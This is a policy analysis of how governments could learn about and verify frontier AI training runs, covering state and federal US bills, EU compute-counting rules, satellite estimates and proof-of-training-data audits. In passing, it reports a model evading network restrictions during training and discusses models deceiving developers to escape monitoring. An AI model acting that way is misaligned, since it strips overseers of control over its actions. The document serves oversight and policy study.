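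A quarter ended between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the publication of its system card, so a summary sent at the end of March could have described the model a week before the public knew about it. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether one did.

### Incidents and employees

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. While negotiating the bill, legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model therefore counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without such harm, but only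 if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The developer's discovery on 16 June that its model is unexpectedly good at hacking would not count as an incident, because the model hasn't done anything yet. An incident rule covers events, but the most useful warnings from a training run are often about abilities. The cases where Mythos Preview got around network restrictions during training would probably not have qualified either, because nobody was hurt.

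An employee who saw the results on 16 June could tell the state much sooner, by contacting the attorney general the same day. SB 53 protects certain staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so a safety tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who watches the loss log may not. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, which excludes some of the outsiders whom companies hire to test their models.

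### Can California check what it is told?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a bargain. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims. The argument for this approach is that AI changes too fast for legislators to write detailed rules, but waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed. Reports under SB 53 would supply evidence for better rules later.

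Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. California would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which a developer running 100,000 chips could treat as a minor expense.

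ARI is right about SB 53, which gives officials papers to read but does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect a company's logs or test a checkpoint. Ziosi concedes part of this by calling on California to strengthen its system of evaluators and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The state has since taken a step in that direction. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 sets up one for registering AI auditors. Certified evaluators would make checks more credible, but they would still need someone to give them access to an unfinished model.

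Officials still have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions, which matters if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### New York and Illinois

Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first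 violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will receive incident reports much sooner than California, but it too will rely on companies to recognise that an incident has occurred.

Illinois's SB 315 is the third such state law. A developer with customers across the country cannot easily follow a different safety process in each state, so it is likely to follow the strictest state's deadline everywhere. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer a single federal law, which the main bill in Congress would provide.

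### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026. It would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports and write the detailed rules. The bill would sort developers into three tiers (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
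|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained or started training a model above 10^26 operations | Report at release, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a published safety framework, yearly audit, registration, internal-use summaries |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

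The spending test sets a much lower revenue bar than SB 53. California would not count a well-funded company as large until it earned $500 million, and it could train enormous models for years before then. But the bill is vaguer than SB 53 about when coverage starts. It copies California's phrase about initiating training but leaves out the words on computing that a developer "intends to use". It also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so the example developer could argue that it has no frontier model until 29 March. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and a few words would fix it. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if training became more efficient, only Congress could bring smaller dangerous models under the law.

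The registry would list companies but not their training runs. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing its name, addresses, main owners and contact details, and renewing the filing each year. Officials would know whom to call, but not that a run had started on 1 March. Under its 2024 proposal, BIS would have known about that run months earlier. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $1 million over the 100 days of pretraining in the example.

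The bill's rules on incidents are stronger than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and theft of weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control. If the term covers a model getting past network restrictions to reach the internet, as Mythos Preview occasionally did in training, the bill would have required Anthropic to report to the government during training. Large developers would also have to send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule.

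### Outside assessors and the power to stop a run

In addition to written reports, the bill would require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess its safety practices continuously. The assessors could request unredacted records and access to staff and systems. This access resembles that of an embedded evaluator, although the bill does not require anyone to work in the company's offices. The assessors would report at least every six months, and within seven days if they concluded that new capabilities had invalidated their last favourable finding.

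In the example, suppose the developer is very large, has a favourable finding on file, and shows its assessors the hacking results on 16 June. If the assessors decide that day that the earlier finding no longer holds, their report must reach the Under Secretary by 23 June. Chaudhry's proposal for the 2024 rule would have given the same date, but here someone outside the company would make the judgement. The developer would then have 21 days to respond, until 14 July, which is 24 days before training ends.

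If the assessors decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 19 June. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. Development includes training, so the Secretary could stop the run with seven weeks of post-training left.

The bill limits this power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The danger must also be present or impending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing where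 the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

An order issued on 19 June would lapse on 3 August unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. Those 45 days would be enough to run more tests, but it would be hard to show that a half-trained model kept inside a company poses an imminent risk of killing 50 people. Officials may find this easier to show once staff use the model on internet-connected systems, but by then some of the harm may already be possible.

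The early warning also covers only the top tier. A smaller developer would face the same emergency power, but it would have no assessors with a duty to alert the Secretary. Officials would have to notice the danger in an incident report, a quarterly summary or a tip. Even in the top tier, assessors could feel pressure not to raise an alarm, because the companies they judge would hire them. The bill's licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and yearly market review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would reduce that pressure, but an assessment firm that depends on one of a handful of clients would still risk losing business by alarming the Secretary.

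In exchange, states would lose the power to impose their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. The trade looks favourable for visibility into training if the federal system works, because the states have nothing like the seven-day reports or the emergency orders. It would be a bad trade if Commerce had too few people to read the reports. The sponsors' summary includes no protection for whistleblowers. California's protections would probably survive, since employment protection is not among the subjects the bill takes from the states, but employees elsewhere would gain no new protection.

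Congress has not voted on the FRONTIER Act. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action since. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session in September and new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill and said it might wait until next year (Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*). As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

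If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act in the next four weeks, before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again. Registration would not start until a year after enactment.

### Reporting how much AI builds AI

All these laws concern models, and none directly requires companies to disclose how they make them. In its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, the advocacy group ARI calls for government visibility into models that companies use internally and into the automation of AI research (ARI, 2026). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the group proposed a framework that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. The framework is not legally binding.

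Officials would learn little about the state of a particular run from such a disclosure, but it would help them judge how long their other information stays useful. If AI systems do much of the research, a company could improve its training methods several times between two quarterly reports, and a forecast from October could be badly out of date by March. Ziosi also warns that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. An SB 53 summary might mention this, since using a model for research is internal use, but the law requires the summary to cover only the resulting catastrophic risks, not how much of the work AI does.

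Companies would have good reasons to resist detailed disclosure. Their research methods are among their most valuable secrets, and there is no standard way to measure what share of research AI performs. The amount of code written by AI would be easy to report but might reveal little about who had the ideas. Officials would learn more by asking the same few questions each time, such as which research tasks a model now completes without help and whether the next training run depends on its work.

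### China's filing duties

China's national Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion. The assessment covers training data as well as the model's answers, so officials learn something about how the company trained the model, but only when it is preparing to launch.

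The measures exclude models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could complete the whole example run and use the model internally without filing under these rules. Officials may hear about large runs informally, through state-backed data centres or contacts with the companies, but such contacts leave no public record. Unlike the EU's notice, the filing system is mainly meant to give the government control over what the public can see and hear from AI, and it was not built to address catastrophic risks during training.

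### Duties by stage of training

The table lists the FRONTIER Act's duties as they would apply to a very large developer. It leaves out information that officials request case by case.

| Instrument | Before and during pretraining | Post-training and internal use | At release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Serious incidents | Continuing safety duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
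| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Framework with forecasts, to the AI Office; tests whose results stay in the company | More tests whose results stay in the company | Model report to the AI Office | None of its own |
| California's SB 53, in force; inspired Illinois's SB 315 | Covered from the start, but no notice of the run | Confidential risk summaries, usually quarterly; incidents within 15 days | Public report on the model | $1 million per violation |
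| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No notice of the run | Incidents within 72 hours | Published safety framework applies | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in committee | Company on a registry, but no notice of the run; training open to suspension | Quarterly summaries, incidents within 72 hours, outside assessors' reports | Public report on the model | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
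| ARI's October 2026 proposal | Disclosure of AI's role in building models | The same disclosure | The same disclosure | None, as it is only a proposal |
| China's 2023 measures, in force | No filing | No filing for purely internal use | Security assessment and algorithm filing for covered public services | Suspension of the service and penalties under other laws |

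## How can training compute be estimated before a run is finished?

Some of these duties begin before training ends, so a developer has to estimate its training compute before the total is final. Outside observers have to make the same estimate with much less information. There are two standard methods, one based on the chips and the other on the model.

### Two ways to count

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

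C = N × H × U × L

Training compute can be estimated as C = N × H × U × L, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, U the utilisation and L the running time in seconds. For the example run, N × H × U is 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

The other method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

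C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, which brings the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters would match the example run's compute if it trained on 57.6 trillion tokens, or 576 billion a day.

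This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should include only the active ones. If the example model had four trillion parameters and used one trillion for each token, someone who knew only the larger figure would overestimate its training compute by a factor of four.

During the run, the developer has access to every quantity in both formulas. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows their number and type and how long the customer has had them, but it may not know the utilisation and has no particular reason to know P or D. Other outsiders usually have to guess at all of these. Epoch AI prefers counting from the model where possible, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilisation.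 For an unfinished run, though, outsiders can normally try only the hardware method.

A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. An outsider who knows the chip but not the number format could be wrong about its peak speed by a factor of two.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that even the companies training a model do not necessarily track exactly how much compute they use. Pretraining compute should be easy to add up from the logs, but the smaller jobs before and after it are easier to lose track of.

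### How utilisation moves the dates

Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 50%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15% to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies, partly because the H800 chips available there have slower memory and connections than the H100. The table shows the example run recalculated for a plausible range of utilisation.

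| Utilisation | FLOP per day | Passes 10^25 | Passes 10^26 | Total after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 × 10^24 | Day 5 (5 March) | Day 47 (16 April) | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 3.5 × 10^24 | Day 3 (3 March) | Day 29 (29 March) | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 4.3 × 10^24 | Day 3 (3 March) | Day 24 (24 March) | 4.3 × 10^26 |

The date for 10^25 hardly changes, but the date for 10^26 changes by more than three weeks, which would matter under the FRONTIER Act's loose wording.

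An official who only wants to know whether the run will eventually qualify needs only a rough estimate of utilisation. Utilisation would have to stay below about 12% for the 100-day run to finish under 10^26 operations, and no developer would willingly waste that much of a 100,000-chip cluster.

### The European Commission's rules

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the most detailed official instructions. Developers may use either formula or any other method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report and document their assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training is complete.

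In the example, a 30% error in either direction would put the date the run crosses 10^26 FLOP anywhere from 23 March to 11 April. This error matters more for runs that end close to a threshold. A developer could estimate in good faith that a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP when it actually took 1.04 × 10^25, and conclude that it did not have to notify anyone.

All operations count equally, whatever the number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could reach the threshold in about half the time on the same chips at the same utilisation.

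Deciding which computing to count is harder. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include everything that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
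| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on synthetic data can add a lot to the total, because a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count the computing for all 100. The rule on reused weights prevents a company from splitting one model's training into several smaller runs and counting each separately. It also means that if the example developer makes three products from the same pretraining, the count for each starts at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

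The annex does not list reinforcement learning separately. The compute used to update the model's parameters clearly counts, and the general rule seems to cover the attempts the model makes along the way. It is less clear whether grading those attempts counts, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but does not mention the compute used to run one. The *Thomson* technical report (2026), which applies the Commission's hardware formula, takes the cautious view and counts 32 Nvidia B200 chips that ran a language model as a judge throughout each stage of reinforcement learning.

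All of this still relies on the developer's own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical system for checking them in any of the three jurisdictions it compared.

### Estimating a data centre from its cooling

Without company data, the best public way to estimate the number of chips in a data centre is to examine its cooling equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that this equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers count the cooling units and their fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat they can remove. From this they work out how much power the computers can use, and divide it by the power needed per chip. They infer the type of chip from what the company had been acquiring about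 three months earlier.

If the example run's chips resembled H100s, Epoch AI's formula would estimate that they use about 145 megawatts for computing, which implies a site large enough to see from space. The cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, but Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the example, that range would correspond to between about 71,000 and 140,000 chips, and the run would pass 10^26 operations between 21 March and 10 April. These figures assume that the outsider has identified the chips correctly and knows the utilisation and the start date. The weakest assumption is that the whole site is working on one model.

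Researchers can check estimates of a data centre's power against permits for backup generators, company statements and sometimes drone images. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Its researchers have also made large mistakes, once estimating 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because they had misidentified the type of cooling. They noticed only because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

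The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's public method lacks detailed instructions for reading the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat. Epoch AI also estimated that, as of 3 December 2026, its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

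### The Horinger estimate

In the November 2026 Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye use the method on a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, about which the company reveals little. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. They excluded one zone as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips because it has far fewer cooling towers than the others. The cooling on the four remaining completed buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing.

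They then judged which buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the blades were moving. They concluded that three buildings were running and that the fourth would be running by December. The site's entry in Epoch AI's public directory, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), puts the power of those three at 170 megawatts, after allowing for reports that only about 76% of the area's racks are occupied.

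No image shows the chips, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales, with a four-month delay between sale and installation, to infer that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They estimated that these would match the performance of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. By their central estimate, Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

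That result is useful for comparing Chinese and American capacity, since even the top of the range is far below Colossus 2, but it would be much less useful for timing a training run. If Huawei used the entire site to train one model with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, with an error range of 21 to 81 days.

The estimate was also slow to appear. Epoch AI dates the third building's operation to an image from 18 August, and it published its report 80 days later, on 6 November. A 100-day pretraining run that started on the day of the image would have been 80% complete by then.

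### From capacity to a single run

An outsider cannot tell from a data centre's size who is using it or for what. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, could host seven copies of the example run at once. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 but Anthropic as its user, so an outsider who assumed that the owner was the user would identify the wrong developer. For another large site, in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips.

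An outsider viewing DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia from above could easily mistake it for a frontier training cluster. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there, but intends to use them to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train on them.

A company's total computing capacity is also not enough to estimate the compute used in a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range is fairly narrow, partly because OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity. But about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development, and the rest went to serving its products.

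The share for final training runs is much smaller. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Suppose a company kept a fleet of 1.74 million H100s for a year, gave half of it to research and a tenth of that half to final runs. It could do one 100-day run on about 320,000 chips, or three 100-day runs on about 106,000 chips each. The yearly total would be the same, but the model from the single run would have three times the training compute of each of the other three.

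Financial information has the same limitation. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as the company's entire spending on research compute. Pretraining in the example costs $360 million to $720 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. Anthropic's reported budget would cover about 6 to 11 such runs, or roughly one if only a tenth of it went to final training.

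Securities filings are more reliable than leaks but no more specific. Anthropic's filing to go public revealed plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The filing also listed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to a 26 October report (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If the example run had been part of that spending, the public would have seen the half-year total seven weeks after the model's release, with no breakdown showing the run's share.

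Chip sales help analysts set an upper limit on what a company or country could train, but only if they can track where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The low end would be enough for nearly three simultaneous training runs of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and the high end for 16.

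Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This can avoid the problem of shared data centres, but a model that is still training normally has no public scores.

Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades by uncertainty. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3 in each direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and duration. If an outsider correctly estimated 3.5 × 10^26 for the example run, the range for a confident estimate would still lie entirely above 10^26. The range for a likely estimate would start lower, at 3.5 × 10^25. Even the range for a speculative estimate would start at 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold.

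### What blurs the total

Reinforcement learning makes the hardware method less accurate, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. Utilisation during reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Denain and Wu's article puts it at 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. If all 100,000 chips in the example spent the 60 days of post-training on reinforcement learning, they would add about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 1% utilisation and 10^26 at 20%. The higher figure is 30% of the pretraining total, equal to the Commission's margin of error.

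Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce a capable model with a small official compute total. Suppose the example model has a trillion active parameters and generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a smaller model, which takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model has 50 billion parameters, and training it on 10 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion, takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, although training the example model took about 50 times as much compute.

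Spreading a run over several sites makes it much harder to see from outside, though the developer can still estimate its compute by adding up the chips at each site. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would need only about 15 megawatts each, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its searches can miss data centres below 100 megawatts. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement especially well, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, because the sites need to exchange parameter updates less often.

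*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a developer could use distributed training to evade the rules. It recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protections and registration of clusters above a certain speed or memory size. The paper also notes that frontier developers prefer to keep their chips together in large clusters. For now, deliberate hiding is probably a smaller problem than uncertainty about which of several visible sites a company is using.

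### Does more compute still mean a more capable model?

Compute became a popular measure because larger runs reliably produced better models, at least among models built in a similar way. It is a less dependable guide when comparing models from different developers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it the largest run in its summary of known models.

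Transformer notes that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If the company had kept to its earlier pattern of increases, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. An outsider who judged the two models by pretraining compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or use software tools, none of which adds to its training compute. Ansari suggests that a model that does more computing per answer might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. The Commission's rules on reused weights and fine-tuning address some other ways of avoiding the threshold, but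 they do not cover this one.

Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. That seems right, because a run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP is worth asking about even if the result is disappointing. But a fixed threshold will become less selective. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and projects that tens to hundreds of models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

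## How could a government check what a developer says about a run?

Suppose the developer in the example sends a government a progress update on 19 April, halfway through pretraining. The developer says that the run has used 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, that 50 days of pretraining remain, that an enclosed checkpoint came from the data and code described in the update, and that it has no other run above 10^26 FLOP under way. Under the laws covered so far, officials would mostly have to take the developer's word for these claims.

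The claim that there is no other run is the hardest to check, because even perfect records of the declared run would not rule out a second one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists three things a government would have to confirm: that the company described its declared computing truthfully, that its known clusters did no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden clusters. A company that wanted to cheat would target the check that was easiest to beat, so the system is only about as strong as that check.

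### Invoices, logs and interviews

An auditor could start with the cloud bills. Cloud companies already record the chips a customer rents, the rental time, power draw and network traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules by keeping records and verifying what customers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the record-keeping as possible today.

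By 19 April the example developer has used 120 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have done at most 4.3 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the auditor can use the invoices to set an upper limit without trusting the developer. The claimed total implies 40% utilisation, which is normal. If the developer had claimed 4 × 10^25 instead, utilisation would be 9%, and the auditor would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

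A developer that owns its chips has no such invoice. Its electricity bill is the nearest substitute, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often officials would mistake other heavy computing for AI training if they relied on power records.

Cloud providers could also use software classifiers to recognise training jobs from their power use and network traffic. These classifiers have reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 large jobs would misclassify about 50. The 95% figure comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. The classifiers also do not reveal what a model is learning.

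A customer could also split a run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. This works better for small runs than for frontier ones. If the example developer used ten providers, each would still supply 10,000 chips for 100 days and bill $36 million to $72 million. Each provider would know that the customer was a large one, but they would have to share information to add up the total.

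The auditor could check how far the run has got by comparing the invoices with the cluster's job records, the loss log and the dates on the saved checkpoints. Suppose the company wanted to look less advanced than it was and passed off its checkpoint from 30 March as the latest. The records leading up to that checkpoint would account for 72 million chip-hours, but the invoices would show 120 million. The company might blame the missing 48 million on hardware failures or abandoned experiments. The auditor could then look for records of restarts and interview several engineers separately.

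A developer could easily alter one log, but it would be much harder to keep every record consistent and get dozens of people to tell the same story. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and well precedented, but they cannot say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people are in on the deception and how well they lie. The auditor would also need good access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, could not directly access relevant infrastructure data when they investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026.

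With that access, an ordinary audit could already check the claims about compute and progress fairly well, and might find a second large run on the same cluster. It would be much worse at checking where the checkpoint came from. A company could train on a large collection of hacking tools and leave it off the list of data without changing its invoices.

### Replaying short pieces of a run

A government could not check a checkpoint's origin by repeating the training and comparing the results. The repeat would cost as much as the original run, and it would produce a different model because small random differences in how chips carry out calculations build up. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, repeated the training of a small image classifier with the same starting point and the same data in the same order. The new model ended up almost as different from the original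 as an independently trained one would be. When they repeated a single training step, the difference was only about a thousandth as large.

Their method therefore replays short pieces of training. They designed it partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model, but a government inspector could follow the same steps:

1. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and records its settings and the data it used at each step. It also records hashes of the data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.
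2. The inspector checks that the starting parameters look random. Otherwise the developer could take a trained model and pretend that training began there.
3. The inspector measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints and picks out the largest moves, where a fake is easiest to detect.
4. The inspector repeats the training between those checkpoints, and accepts the record if the results match closely enough.

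The test for a random start typically needed only about seven training steps on the smaller of two models, and one step on the larger, to detect that training had begun. The checkpoints that developers normally save were frequent enough, so storage was not a problem.

Other researchers later found ways to fake records that would pass these checks. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to fix these weaknesses in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In their version, called proof-of-training-data, the developer hands over all the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.

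One of their tests relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For any piece of text, the inspector calculates

memorisation = average loss on text the model never trained on − loss on this text

A text's score is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on that text, so if those losses are 2.10 and 2.04, the score is 0.06. If the developer's record is accurate, the average score for a batch of data peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then falls. The peak is missing if the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped the data.

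A hash of the whole dataset determines the model's starting point and the order of the training data, so the developer can't choose convenient ones. Changing even one character of the dataset would produce a completely different order, which makes it very hard to find a harmless-looking dataset that could have produced the same model. A developer that adds new data partway through, as many do, can repeat the procedure for each new batch.

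Checking 1% of the data in this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. For the example run, the inspector would need about 1,300 chips working alongside the developer's 100,000. Choi and colleagues tried several forms of cheating using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

| What the developer does | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two runs to hide the early data of one | The parameters jump suddenly, and the model has no memory of the older data |
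| Invents checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The memorisation test exposes the invented checkpoints |
| Lists data it never used | The memorisation test flags even small omissions |
| Trains on extra data it does not list | The memorisation test misses it, but replay can reveal it |

Unlisted data is the biggest worry, because a developer that breaks a rule on training data would leave that data off the list. Replaying a segment of the run exposes the omission only if the developer used the unlisted data in that segment. Suppose the run has 100 segments and the developer used unlisted data in two of them. An inspector who replays ten at random has a 19% chance of hitting at least one. If the developer used it in half the segments, the chance is above 99.9%. Large amounts of unlisted data can also cause a visible jump in the parameters, which helps the inspector choose segments to replay,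 but a modest amount in a few segments could go undetected.

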